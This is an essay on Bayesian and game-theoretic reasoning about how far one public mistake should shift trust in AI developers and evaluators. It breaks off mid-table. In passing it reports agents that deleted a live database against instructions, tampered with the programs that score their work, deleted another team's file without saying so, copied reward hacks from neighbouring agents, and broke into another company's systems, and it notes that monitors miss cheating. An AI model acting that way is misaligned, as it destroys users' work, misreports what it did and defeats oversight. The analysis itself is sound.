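# How much one visible mistake should change trust in an AI developer or evaluator

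## What observers are judging when they see a mistake

People who rely on AI systems can rarely check the work themselves, so they go by what they know of the company that built the system or whoever tested it. They tend to revise their opinion of the developer or tester when something goes wrong in public. How much they should revise it is partly a question of probability theory, which deals with learning from a single piece of evidence, and partly one of game theory, because companies know that outsiders are watching and act accordingly.

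On 6 October 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, and the next day it withdrew three of them over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The withdrawal is a visible mistake, meaning a failure that outsiders learn of, which may not be the only failure that occurred. A reader needs to know who failed, at what, and out of how many attempts before concluding that nobody checked the other 719 manuscripts, or that three bad papers in 722 is a fine record.

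### Who failed, and at what

An observer may be judging the AI system itself, its developer (the company or laboratory that builds it) or an evaluator (a person or body that tests, audits, ranks or certifies AI systems or their developers). These are easy to confuse. In July 2025 a coding agent on Replit, a platform for writing software, reportedly deleted a live database during a code freeze, despite repeated instructions to change nothing. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) lists the case among 487 public disclosures about AI agents, which are systems that act through software tools. The agent acted against its instructions, but it could delete the database only because somebody had given it the access to do so, which was a human decision about how to set up the product.

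An evaluator who had passed such an agent beforehand would also bear some responsibility, but might not have been careless. InjecAgent, a test suite for agents, has 1,054 cases, and an attacker triggers the failure in every one. The registry holds 92 failures that involved no attacker. An evaluator who ran only InjecAgent, however carefully, could not have caught a deletion like the one on Replit.

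Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, separate trust in an AI assistant from trust in its developer, and say that trust is always in someone for some task. Commentators often miss these distinctions. In October 2025 OpenAI's vice president for science, Kevin Weil, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the model had only collected existing answers from the internet. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, took the blunder as a sign that the company's path to super-intelligent machines was "looking ever fuzzier". The blunder was good evidence about how carefully OpenAI's executives check a claim before posting it, but much weaker evidence about the model's limits, since Weil made the false statement. Loss of trust in parties or systems other than the one that failed,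 known as spillover, can be reasonable, but only if something links them, such as two products running on the same model.

Mistakes can also reflect on different qualities. *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (O'Neill and Bardrick, 2017) lists three qualities for judging any institution: honesty in claims and commitments, competence at the relevant tasks, and reliability in both. For AI cases, it helps to split competence into skill (can they do it?) and care (did they check?), and to add willingness to correct mistakes. A competence failure is then a failure of skill or care, while an integrity failure, such as concealing an incident, is dishonesty or a broken promise.

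One event can count against a party in one respect and in its favour in another. Withdrawing a paper within a day shows both a lapse of care and a readiness to correct mistakes. The sign error did not break a promise. OpenAI had attached a warning to the manuscripts, quoted by Fortnow (2026) in *OpenAI Math Collection*, that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", meaning the results without a version that a computer can check.

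An earlier release shows the reverse case, in which the work was skilled but its honesty was in doubt. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* came with a computer-checkable proof of every result, so the mathematics was sound. But experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, which contradicted the company's statement that the problems had seen no progress for at least a decade. This was a competence failure if nobody had searched the literature properly, or an integrity failure if somebody knew of the papers and left them out. The two look the same from outside, and many disputes about AI companies stall because of this.

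After a competence failure, an observer thinks somewhat less of the party's work, but after an integrity failure the observer must also discount the party's own reports, which may be most of the available evidence. O'Neill gives the example of Bernie Madoff, who defrauded investors of billions over almost two decades while his clients thought they were looking at an excellent track record. O'Neill therefore advises aiming for well-placed trust and well-placed mistrust, not simply more trust. The same caution applies to trust repair, which covers both what a party says or does to regain trust after a failure and the effect this has, because an apology may restore trust whether or not the party deserves it.

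Whether an AI system can have integrity at all is in dispute. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026) ties honesty to trust rather than mere reliance, and concludes that researchers who do not see their system as something one could trust should focus on its reliability as a tool. Manzini and colleagues hold that present systems lack the motives and commitments that a real betrayal requires. Ordinary users seem not to make the distinction. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) cites a study in which people judged chatbots much as they judge other humans, on integrity as well as competence, though this does not settle whether chatbots have integrity. In practice, the developer's integrity is usually easier to assess than the system's. Manzini and colleagues imagine an assistant that a user treats as a trusted friend when booking holidays, but that is designed to favour airlines and hotels that have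 paid for privileged access. The user has a complaint against the company even if every booking goes through correctly.

### Prior, likelihood ratio and update

Suppose an observer believes, from experience, that 20 out of 100 developers are unreliable. Before seeing a mistake, the observer would put the chance that any one of them is unreliable at 20%. This probability is called the prior.

Over the next year, serious mistakes come to light at 10 of the 20 unreliable developers and 8 of the 80 reliable ones. Such a mistake is five times as likely at an unreliable developer (one in two) as at a reliable one (one in ten), and this ratio of five is called the likelihood ratio. The observer then reads that a developer has made such a mistake. It must be one of the 18, and 10 of those are unreliable, so the chance that it is unreliable rises from 20% to about 56%. This change in belief in response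 to evidence is called the update.

If the work is so hard that mistakes also come to light at 32 of the 80 reliable developers, with the other numbers unchanged, the likelihood ratio drops to 1.25. The developer in the news is then one of 42 with a visible mistake, and the chance that it is unreliable is 24%. The headline would be the same in both cases, but the update is about a ninth of the size. The observer needs to know how much rarer such a mistake would be if the developer or evaluator were good at its job, which people arguing over how embarrassing the mistake was tend to miss.

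### Why a count of mistakes is not enough

A failure rate is the share of comparable tasks on which a party fails. To calculate it, an observer needs to know how many times the party could have failed. A developer that gets one paper in 200 wrong should expect three or four flawed papers in a batch of 722, while a developer with the same error rate that publishes two papers a year may go decades without one.

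The right denominator depends on the question. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. A reader who wants to know how likely a given manuscript is to be sound needs the 722 manuscripts as the base. The model's success rate is measured over the 4,000 problems, and the withdrawals barely change it. A count of successes also needs a denominator. When OpenAI announced its ten earlier results, Willison (2026) pointed out that there was no information on how many problems the company had tried without reaching a solution.

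A missing denominator can reverse a conclusion. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) asked how often chatbots encouraged thoughts of suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, when American users sought support for those thoughts. They found two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely on news reports, which looks like a sixfold deterioration. They then estimated the totals.

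| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching entries in the incident database | 2 | 12 |
| Estimated conversations of this kind | 4 million | 12 million |
| Estimated conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Bad responses per 100 conversations | 60 | 33 |

So the chatbots became safer per conversation, but the number of bad conversations rose. A parent deciding whether to allow a chatbot cares about the 33, while a health ministry may care more about the 4 million. These estimates are a better guide than two and twelve, although they are rough. They apply OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to all its competitors, and Mengesha and colleagues give only about 59% weight to the interpretation that use is growing while harm per use falls.

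The same gap affects comparisons between companies. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) links OpenAI to more incidents than any company that files with the US securities regulator except Alphabet. ChatGPT had roughly 850 million weekly users by the end of 2025. A product with that many users would have many incidents even at a very low failure rate.

### Which mistakes come to light

Even with a good denominator, the mistakes that outsiders see are not a fair sample of the mistakes that happen. Mengesha and colleagues describe a series of filters. Somebody has to notice the harm, recognise that an AI system caused it, record it and report it, and the report then has to be picked up by a database and fit its definition of an incident. A chatbot that produces something shocking in English and goes viral passes these filters easily. A credit-scoring model that marks down certain postcodes in a country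 where few people speak English may run for years and be replaced without anyone identifying the problem. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) adds that the press prefers surprising and controversial incidents, and that only a very small fraction of press-reported incidents reach the AI Incident Database.

In the registry that Kumar and colleagues built, the share of records involving real harm depends heavily on who reported them. Of the 487 records, 285 come from researchers who demonstrated a weakness or reported one responsibly, and only five of those involved real harm. Of the other 202, 179 did. In the main group they analysed, 24% of the records involved real harm. That share rises to 31% without the records from one prolific website and to 40% without the ten largest sources, although the agents are the same. A developer that invites researchers to report flaws, and publishes what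 they find, will have a longer list of known faults than one that does neither.

Selection in which mistakes become public also changes the likelihood ratio. In the first set of developers, 10 unreliable and 8 reliable ones made a serious mistake. If the unreliable ones hide eight of their ten mistakes, the public sees ten mistakes, two of them from unreliable developers. An observer who reads about one of the ten should put the chance that its developer is unreliable at 20%, the same as before. Even an accurate report of a mistake would then give the observer no evidence about whether that developer is reliable.

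### Belief and conduct

How much to change one's mind is a separate question from what to do. Suppose that checking a proof takes a mathematician one day, and that building on a false one wastes fifty. Checking saves time on average if the chance of an error is above one in fifty. A mathematician whose estimate of that chance rises from one in sixty to one in forty-five has hardly changed opinion, but should start checking. A colleague whose estimate rises from one in a thousand to one in a hundred now thinks an error is ten times as likely, but should continue without checking because the chance is still below one in fifty.

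Scott Alexander works through a case of the second sort on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Someone thinks a lab leak has about a 20% chance per decade of starting a pandemic. If they then learned that Covid began that way, they should, on plausible assumptions, raise that estimate to 27.5%. But anyone who would ban dangerous virus research at 27.5% should probably also want to ban it at 20%, so the discovery would make little difference to the right policy.

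People may also have to act differently after an event that doesn't change what they believe. New Orleans needs aid after a hurricane even if meteorologists learn nothing from it. In Alexander's view, Hollywood insiders learned little from the accusations against the film producer Harvey Weinstein, but the accusations gave people who wanted action a moment to act together. Penalties can work in a similar way. A fine for a late safety report may be right even if everyone already knew the company was slow, because it gives that company and others a reason to file future reports on time.

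### Overreaction and excuse

One way observers can go wrong is to treat a single failure as conclusive. A well-known example is algorithm aversion, the tendency to avoid an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it errs less than the human alternative. Alexander describes another example from the effective altruism movement, which tries to do good by calculation. After the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a prominent supporter, people told the movement that companies need strong boards. After OpenAI's board tried and failed to remove its chief executive, they told it that overly strong boards are dangerous. People who change their views as much as possible after each disaster will keep swinging between opposite conclusions.

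The opposite error is to excuse every failure. Some failures are bound to happen, so an observer can dismiss each one as expected, but an observer who always does this will never discover that a developer is bad. Alexander, who argues mostly against overreaction, allows several exceptions. An event may expose a flaw in the observer's whole picture, or may be something the observer had thought nearly impossible. A spouse who cheats at the first opportunity has also given good grounds for expecting it again. People who disagree about an AI company's latest failure often disagree about whether it is one of these exceptions or an accident that any competent company will have from time to time.

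## Probability theory: how far one failure should move an estimated failure rate

How far one failure should move an estimated failure rate depends as much on the evidence behind the estimate as on the estimate itself. Two observers may both estimate that a developer fails on about 1% of its tasks, one after watching it do a thousand tasks and the other by guessing from what similar companies do. They would be right to react very differently to its next failure.

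### Adding one failure to a record

The earlier example simplified matters by sorting 100 developers into reliable and unreliable. A failure rate can lie anywhere between 0% and 100%, and an observer usually finds some rates more plausible than others. Statisticians often describe such a belief with a beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), which gives each possible rate p a weight proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹. The numbers a and b work roughly like counts of past failures and successes, respectively. The average of the distribution, a/(a + b), is the failure rate the observer expects.

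Suppose the party then fails at its next task. If its true failure rate is p, that failure had probability p, so the observer multiplies the weight of each possible rate by p. The new weights are proportional to pᵃ(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹, the formula for Beta(a + 1, b), and the expected rate moves from a/(a + b) to (a + 1)/(a + b + 1). After a success the observer multiplies by 1 − p instead, which adds one to b. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) gives the general result that r failures in n tasks turn Beta(a, b) into Beta(a + r, b + n − r). This is called the beta-binomial update because the number of failures in n independent tasks follows a binomial distribution.

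The three priors in this table all have an expected rate of 1%.

| Prior | Equivalent tally | After one failure | After one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(0.1, 9.9) | 0.1 failures in 10 tasks | 10% | 0.91% |
| Beta(1, 99) | 1 failure in 100 tasks | 1.98% | 0.99% |
| Beta(10, 990) | 10 failures in 1,000 tasks | 1.10% | 0.999% |

Beta(10, 990) suits an observer with a long record of results. That observer can be about 95% sure that the failure rate lies between 0.5% and 1.7%, and an eleventh failure barely changes the estimate. Beta(1, 99) suits a buyer who saw one failure in a pilot of 100 tasks. A second failure doubles that buyer's estimate.

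Beta(0.1, 9.9) describes the beliefs of someone who knows what companies of this kind are like but has seen almost nothing of this one, since no actual record could contain a tenth of a failure. It gives about a two-thirds chance that the rate is below one in 1,000, and a 6% chance that it is above one in 20, as if most such companies were excellent and a few were bad. A company that fails the first time anyone checks is probably not one of the excellent ones, so the estimate rises tenfold.

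However far the failure raised the estimate, it takes 99 successes in a row to bring it back to 1%. In the thin-record case, the failure raised the estimate by nine percentage points, whereas a success in its place would have lowered it by less than a tenth of a point. This asymmetry is correct here, though people complain that trust takes years to build and a moment to lose. The observer expected 99 successes for every failure, so the small decreases and the large increase balance out on average.

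### How bad the rate could still be

Someone deciding whether a system is safe enough to use may care more about the highest failure rate that is plausible given the record than about the expected rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures in n tasks is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small. That chance drops to 5% when np reaches 3, so after n tasks without a failure, an observer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. The chance of at most one failure is about e⁻ⁿᵖ(1 + np), which drops to 5% when np reaches 4.74. One failure in n tasks therefore raises the upper bound to about 4.74/n.

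For 300 tasks, these bounds are 1% with no failures and 1.6% with one. If an observer starts with a Beta(1, 1) prior, which treats every failure rate as equally likely, the single failure doubles the expected rate but raises the upper bound by only 58%. Both bounds are higher than people tend to assume from a clean record. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 tasks, a tester needs about 3,000 tasks without a failure, or about 4,740 with one.

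Littlewood and Wright asked what should happen when a system fails such a test and its developer repairs it. They studied software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The electricity company wanted 99% confidence that the software would fail on fewer than one in 1,000 demands, meaning situations in which it has to shut the reactor down. That takes 4,602 simulated demands without a failure. If the software fails partway through, engineers find the fault and remove it. One proposal was to treat the repaired software as new and make it pass the same test from the beginning. This sounds strict because the software gets no credit for its performance before the failure.

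Littlewood and Wright show that restarting the test after a failure can be too lenient, because it discards the evidence from that failure. A failure near the start of the test suggests poor workmanship or a design that is too complicated. If the developer can restart the test as often as it likes, even a bad program will eventually get through 4,602 demands by luck.

They worked out two alternatives that use the whole test record. One keeps the original goal of 99% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. With one failure, meeting that goal takes 6,635 demands in total. The other sets a goal for future performance, in this version a 99% chance of no failure in the next 46 demands. They chose 46 so that a first test with no failures would again take 4,602 demands. With one failure, the total is 9,229.

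| Demand on which the software fails | Further clean demands, goal for the rate | Further clean demands, goal for future performance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,634 | 9,228 |
| 1,000 | 5,635 | 8,229 |
| 2,033 | 4,602 | 7,196 |
| 4,602 | 2,033 | 4,627 |

If the goal is set for the failure rate, software that fails on the very last demand faces a second test less than half as long as the first, whereas if the goal is set for future performance, the second test is always longer. Littlewood and Wright prefer the goal for future performance. It gives the more intuitive result, but the better reason is that it accounts for unlikely but high failure rates. Being 99% sure that the rate is below 0.1% leaves open how high it might be in the remaining 1% of cases, which can matter a great deal to anyone who has to live with the system. A forecast of future performance has to include those cases.

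Neither alternative gives the developer credit for the repair. Software faults differ by orders of magnitude in how often they cause failures, so removing one may have made almost no difference. But neither alternative allows for a repair that makes the software worse, which Littlewood and Wright admit is a gap. The tests also assume that demands are independent and that simulated demands resemble real ones. These conditions are easier to meet for a reactor than for a chatbot, whose users may soon make entirely new kinds of requests.

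If a developer scraps the failed program and writes another, Littlewood and Wright think some of the evidence should still carry over, because the failure may show that the team is weak or that the problem is hard. AI developers often respond to a failure by releasing a new model. If the same people built and checked the new model in the same way, evidence about the old model should still affect the new one's estimated failure rate.

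### How much the parties differ

For any prior, whether or not it is a beta distribution, the expected failure rate after one failure is m + v/m, where m is the expected rate before the failure and v is the variance of the possible rates. An observer who is certain of the rate has a v of zero, so the failure changes nothing. If the possible rates lie far apart, v is large and the failure is good evidence that the true rate is near the high end.

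AI systems differ widely in at least one respect, how often they cheat. In December 2026 Gray Swan, the security startup behind the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, began publishing how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, for example by tampering with the program that scores their work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. Cheating rates ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

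Suppose a company buys an AI service from a supplier that will not say which model is behind it, and that the model is equally likely to be any of the five in the next table. On the first task, the company either catches the system cheating or sees it do the task honestly.

| Model | Cheating rate | Probability at the start | After one cheat | After one honest run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 20% | 0.6% | 26.6% |
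| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 20% | 3.2% | 25.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 20% | 6.3% | 24.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 20% | 40.2% | 13.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 20% | 49.6% | 10.0% |
| **Expected rate on the next task** | | **25%** | **52%** | **16%** |

One cheat raises the expected rate from 25% to 52%, because the model is now about 90% likely to be Grok 4.7 or Gemini 3.8 Flash. A second cheat would raise it only to 57%. If the supplier had promised that the model was one of the three with the lowest rates, the first cheat would have raised the estimate from 4.3% to 6.3%. A cheat moves the estimate much less when the candidates have similar rates, because it does less to distinguish between them.

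Now suppose the company knows that it is running GPT-6.2 Astra and has logged eight cheats in 1,000 of its own runs. A cheat on the next run raises its estimate of the model's cheating rate from 0.8% to 0.9%. A long record also limits the change for a model that cheats often. If Grok 4.7 has cheated 509 times in 1,000 runs, a 510th cheat barely changes the estimate.

The published rates are less certain than a rate calculated from a log of 1,000 runs. Gray Swan's test has 25 scenarios and repeats each variant five times, and Faisal reports that the 4.1% estimate for another model, Claude Opus 5.5, has a range of 1.2% to 7.8%. Users who rely on the tracker alone should therefore revise their estimate somewhat more after a cheat than users with a long log, especially if their tasks are very different from the scenarios. The product's name may also not be enough to identify the model, if the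 developer can change it without telling anyone.

### Alexander's case for small updates

Scott Alexander's 2024 argument against learning much from dramatic events assumes someone who already has a good idea of the rate. In the lab-leak example, this person gives even odds to two theories before Covid. The chance of a pandemic from a leak is 33% per decade under one theory and 10% under the other, so the expected chance is about 21%. If Covid proves to be a lab leak, the theory of frequent leaks becomes about 76% likely, and the expected chance rises to 27.5%. If Covid proves to have a natural origin, the expected chance falls to about 20%.

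The update is modest because the two theories imply fairly similar leak rates. A leak in a given decade is only 3.3 times as likely under one as under the other, and there is no third theory under which leaks are practically impossible or happen every year.

Alexander applies the same reasoning to the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001. Smaller attacks had been happening every few years and larger ones every decade or so. Someone who had extended that pattern might have expected an enormous attack about once every fifty years, prepared for it, and seen no need to change the preparations when it came. The United States has had more than a hundred mass shootings, so people who want to know which political side commits more of them should count them all, treating the latest as one case among many.

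Some news is even less informative. Alexander imagines a community of 10,000 people in which 10% have sexually harassed someone. A report of one case proves only that there is at least one harasser, when a sensible reader already believed there were about 1,000. A report that a widely used chatbot gave somebody a terrible answer is similarly uninformative.

In some of Alexander's exceptions, such as the spouse who cheats at the first opportunity, the possible rates are far apart. A faithful spouse's rate is near zero and an unfaithful one's may be high, so a single instance of cheating nearly settles which kind of spouse one has. Another exception is an attack that turns out to be the work of a powerful group new to terrorism. The pattern of past attacks cannot have included that group, so it is no longer a good way to predict future attacks.

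The argument is also consistent with a strong public reaction, like the one to the Weinstein accusations. Many people may know about a problem but be unsure whether others would support them if they acted. After a dramatic event, everyone knows that everyone else has heard about it too, so they can expect support. A sudden wave of demands for AI regulation after an accident is therefore poor evidence of how much anyone learned from it, since some of the people making the demands will have held the same opinion for years.

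The argument is weakest in assuming that observers started with a considered estimate. Several of Alexander's readers objected that most people had none. The general public, unlike Hollywood insiders, learned a lot from the accusations against Weinstein. Someone who had vaguely assumed that scientists are too careful to let a virus escape never held the 21% estimate, and would be right to update a lot after learning of a leak.

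I think the objection accurately describes most people who read about AI failures, so their priors are closer to Beta(0.1, 9.9) than to Beta(10, 990).

It does not determine what their final estimate should be, though. A reader who has never wondered how often AI companies withdraw papers can look up how often other companies and university departments do, and will usually learn more from an hour of this than from the event itself.

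Failures can also show that the existing record was wrong. One of the replies to Alexander describes a shop whose daily stock check shows about $200 of goods missing. The manager then learns that the check missed a single theft of $500. Although this is only one theft, the $200 figure is no longer reliable, and the true losses might be many times higher. Records of AI behaviour have the same weakness. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, treats its own counts of cheating as lower bounds because the automated monitor that reads the agents' work may miss some cases. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) contrasts an earlier audit that found cheating in 3.4% of successful runs with a new one that found it in 37.1% of passes on a cybersecurity benchmark. When a failure gets past a check, an observer should lower the effective size of every clean record that relied on the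 same check.

### When one failure should change a great deal

Suppose a developer introduces a new procedure for checking results before publishing them. An observer thinks there is a 95% chance that the procedure is sound, in which case 0.1% of published results are wrong, and a 5% chance that it is unsound, in which case 5% are wrong. The observer's expected failure rate is 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 5%, or about 0.35%.

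The observer then picks one result at random, checks it and finds that it is wrong. In 100,000 random checks, 95,000 would involve a sound procedure, and 95 of those would find a wrong result. The other 5,000 would involve an unsound procedure, and 250 of those would find a wrong result. So 250 of the 345 wrong results come from an unsound procedure, and the observer should now think it about 72% likely that the procedure is unsound. The expected failure rate rises to 3.7%, more than ten times what it was.

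This observer started with a good opinion of the developer and updated rationally. The update is large because an error is fifty times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other, compared with 3.3 times in the lab-leak example. A second error in another random check would raise the probability of the unsound procedure to 99%. If the first error were instead followed only by correct results, it would take 78 of them to bring the probability back down to 5%.

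The conclusion depends on the assumed numbers, so people who disagree about a real case can compare their numbers to find out where they disagree. If an unsound procedure let through errors in only 0.2% of results, the same discovery would raise the probability that the procedure is unsound from 5% to about 10% and leave the expected error rate almost unchanged. A previous record matters even more. With the original error rates, if the observer had checked 100 results and found them all correct before finding the error, the probability that the procedure is unsound would end up below 2%. A developer with a long, well-checked record can therefore ask for some patience after a mistake, but its claim is weaker if it has just replaced the procedure that produced the record.

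To judge whether a mistake belongs in this category, an observer has to ask how it could have got through a sound procedure, because the harm it did is a poor guide. A subtle gap in a 200-page proof can invalidate the whole result, yet careful reviewers miss such gaps. A reference to a nonexistent paper may do no harm, but anyone who checked the references would have caught it, so it is better evidence that nobody checked. *Bayesian updating in real life* makes the related point that people should be able to picture in detail how each hypothesis would work before they assign it a probability.

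An observer who cannot say what a sound checking procedure would include, or which errors it would catch, has no basis for the 0.1% figure.

### Failures that share a cause

Failures are often correlated, but every calculation so far has treated them as independent. *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses* gives the example of a sick patient who gets a false negative on a medical test. A second test of the same kind is likely to be wrong too, because whatever caused the first error is probably still there. The second result therefore adds little, and a doctor who treats it as independent evidence will be far too confident that the patient is healthy.

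Two errors found independently made it 99% likely that the checking procedure was unsound. If both errors come from one faulty line of code, so that anyone who found the first could have predicted the second, the probability should stay at about 72%. For the same reason, OpenAI's three withdrawals over one sign error are weaker evidence about its checking than three unrelated errors would have been.

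When outcomes share causes, each task adds less information about the average failure rate. By a standard formula, if the outcomes of any two tasks have a correlation of ρ, then n tasks carry about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, a hundred tasks carry about as much information as five independent ones. This applies to successes as well as failures, so a developer that reports a hundred clean runs on nearly identical tasks has not shown that the failure rate is below 3%. The 3/n bound holds only for independent tasks.

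Agents that work together can create such correlations by copying one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six leading models. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Labelling a cheat as rejected did not stop most agents from copying it. If fifty agents in one of these networks cheat, most may be copying a few others, which would make their cheating much weaker evidence about the underlying model than fifty cheats by agents working alone.

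The other 49 still matter. Someone who wants to know how the model behaves in general should count causes, but someone about to rely on the next agent in the same network should expect it to cheat far more often than an isolated one. The effect can also outlast the original task. Vaid gave agents a new problem and an empty record of their teammates' work. Among those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. A user who catches one agent cheating therefore has reason to distrust the rest of its team, including on other work, even if the model's general failure rate has hardly changed.

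## Game theory: honesty, concealment and punishment

A developer partly controls what observers learn about it, because it decides how carefully to check its work and whether to publish a failure. It makes these decisions knowing that customers and regulators will react. Game theorists study such situations with reputation models, in which observers infer a party's hidden type (its lasting motives or abilities) from its actions.

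### What one revealing act can prove

*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) models a chain store with a monopoly in many towns. In each town in turn, a different rival decides whether to enter. If the rival enters, the chain can share the market or start a price war. A weak chain loses money by fighting, while a strong one prefers to fight. Rivals see how the chain responded in the past but don't know whether it is weak or strong.

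If potential rivals were certain that the chain store was weak, it could not scare them off. It would not fight in the last town, because there would be no later rivals to deter. Fighting in the second-last town would then be pointless too, since it could not change what happens in the last one, and the same reasoning extends back to the first town.

A small doubt is enough to change this. In Kreps and Wilson's example, rivals think there is a 10% chance that the chain is strong, and a rival enters only if it thinks the chance of a fight is below 50%. A strong chain always fights. A weak one would fight in the early towns too, because one price war costs less than losing all the later towns to competition. Rivals therefore stay out until only three towns are left. In the first of those towns, a weak chain fights with probability 1/3. If the chain fights there, rivals raise their estimate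 of the chance that it is strong from 10% to 25%. If it shares the market, they know it is weak, and all the remaining rivals enter.

In the chain-store game, sharing a market with a new competitor even once can end a chain's reputation for being strong, because a strong chain would never do it. Few failures by AI developers are this revealing, since even a very careful developer has accidents. Falsifying a test result comes much closer, because an honest developer would have no reason to do it.

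Good behaviour may prove very little. Rivals learn nothing from a fight in an early town, because both types would have fought. Similarly, a developer that admits its failures while it has years of business to protect may be honest by inclination, or may only be protecting that business. Observers learn more from what it does when honesty would hurt it now and it has little future business to lose.

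Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, define a reputation as what others believe about a party's unknown characteristics and use to predict its behaviour. In their version of the chain-store game, even a slight suspicion that the chain follows a fixed rule, such as fighting every entrant, can deter rivals. Without that suspicion, even a long history of price wars would not convince anyone that the next entrant would face one. Milgrom and Roberts also find that firms will pay more for a reputation they can use more often.

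### Why noisy monitoring wears a reputation away

The rivals can see exactly what the chain did, but people watching an AI developer mostly see incidents, which depend on luck as well as care. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, prove that under such noisy monitoring a party cannot permanently keep a reputation for behaviour it does not truly prefer.

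Reputation models compare a committed type, which always behaves in a certain way, with a normal type, which would rather behave differently but may imitate the committed one. Suppose careful developers have an incident in 5% of their releases and careless ones in 15%, and observers are 99% sure that a developer is careful. If it skips its checks once and an incident follows, they will still be 97% sure. Because the developer loses so little trust, it will be tempted to skip them again. But after 100 unchecked releases with 15 incidents, observers would be only about 8% sure that it is careful.

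If observers could see the checks directly, one skipped check would expose the developer, and fear of exposure could keep it careful indefinitely. Noisy observation removes that threat because, as Cripps and colleagues explain, a single lapse eventually does a trusted party almost no harm, though many lapses together reveal its type.

The theorem describes the very long run, and a company may profit from an undeserved reputation for decades before it loses it. The theorem also doesn't apply to behaviour that the company would choose anyway. For example, a reputation for checking can last if customers' contracts make checking cheaper than not checking at every release.

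Keeping observers from ever becoming certain also preserves the incentive. *Reputation in Markets* (Wolitzky, 2024) describes a model in which the firm's type may be redrawn at random in each period. Customers always have some doubt, so the firm has a reason to keep proving itself if the effort required is small enough. A change of management at an AI developer might have a similar effect. It would also make the old record less relevant, so observers should react more strongly to the first failure under new management.

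### One concealment and ten disclosures

Suppose 1,000 developers have each had one serious incident, and 100 of them are dishonest. Suppose also that 30% of the dishonest developers hide their incident and 1% of the honest ones do, perhaps because a manager panics. Then 30 dishonest developers and nine honest ones hide theirs. If an observer learns that a developer hid its incident, the chance that it is dishonest rises from 10% to 30 in 39, or about 77%.

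The other 961 developers disclose, and 70 of them are dishonest, so a disclosure lowers the chance of dishonesty only from 10% to about 7%. One concealment multiplies the odds of dishonesty by 30, while each disclosure divides them by about 1.4, so it takes about ten disclosures to undo one concealment.

The asymmetry is large because dishonest developers in this example disclose most of their incidents. Like the weak chain store, they imitate the better type most of the time. Different assumptions give quite different results:

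| Honest developers hide | Dishonest developers hide | Chance of dishonesty after one concealment | After one disclosure | Disclosures that undo one concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30% | 77% | 7% | about 10 |
| 10% | 30% | 25% | 8% | 4 to 5 |
| 1% | 90% | 91% | 1% | about 2 |

A cover-up should destroy trust only if honest developers almost never hide anything, and that assumption may be too optimistic. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models an AI laboratory that has found a dangerous capability in its own research. A warning helps others prepare, but it is also evidence of the laboratory's progress, which may lead a competitor to invest sooner. An honest developer could stay silent for this reason, though silence is not necessarily safer. Ding shows that if the laboratory's only benefit from warning is a lower risk of a shared accident, the warnings it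 chooses to give reduce that risk, even though they sometimes speed up the competitor.

The calculation also assumes that hidden incidents are equally likely to be exposed whoever hid them, but dishonest developers may have more practice at hiding them. If only one in ten of their concealments is exposed, compared with half of those by honest developers, three dishonest developers are exposed for every four or five honest ones. The chance that an exposed developer is dishonest is then 40%.

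Observers also have to be sure that the developer knew about the incident. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computer systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) reports that OpenAI recognised the intruders as its own only after Hugging Face announced the break-in. OpenAI could not have concealed an incident it hadn't noticed, so its silence up to that point is evidence of poor monitoring, and the 77% does not apply.

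Finally, the ten disclosures have to be of incidents that a dishonest developer might well have hidden. Honest and dishonest developers will both publish minor bugs and admit to an accident that a journalist is about to report. Such disclosures have a likelihood ratio close to one, so a developer cannot restore the trust lost through a cover-up by publishing a hundred of them.

### Why the more open developer can look worse

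Suppose two developers each carry out 10,000 tasks. The open one fails on 1% of them and publishes 80% of its failures, while the secretive one fails on 4% and publishes 10%.

| | Open developer | Secretive developer |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 100 | 400 |
| Published failures | 80 | 40 |

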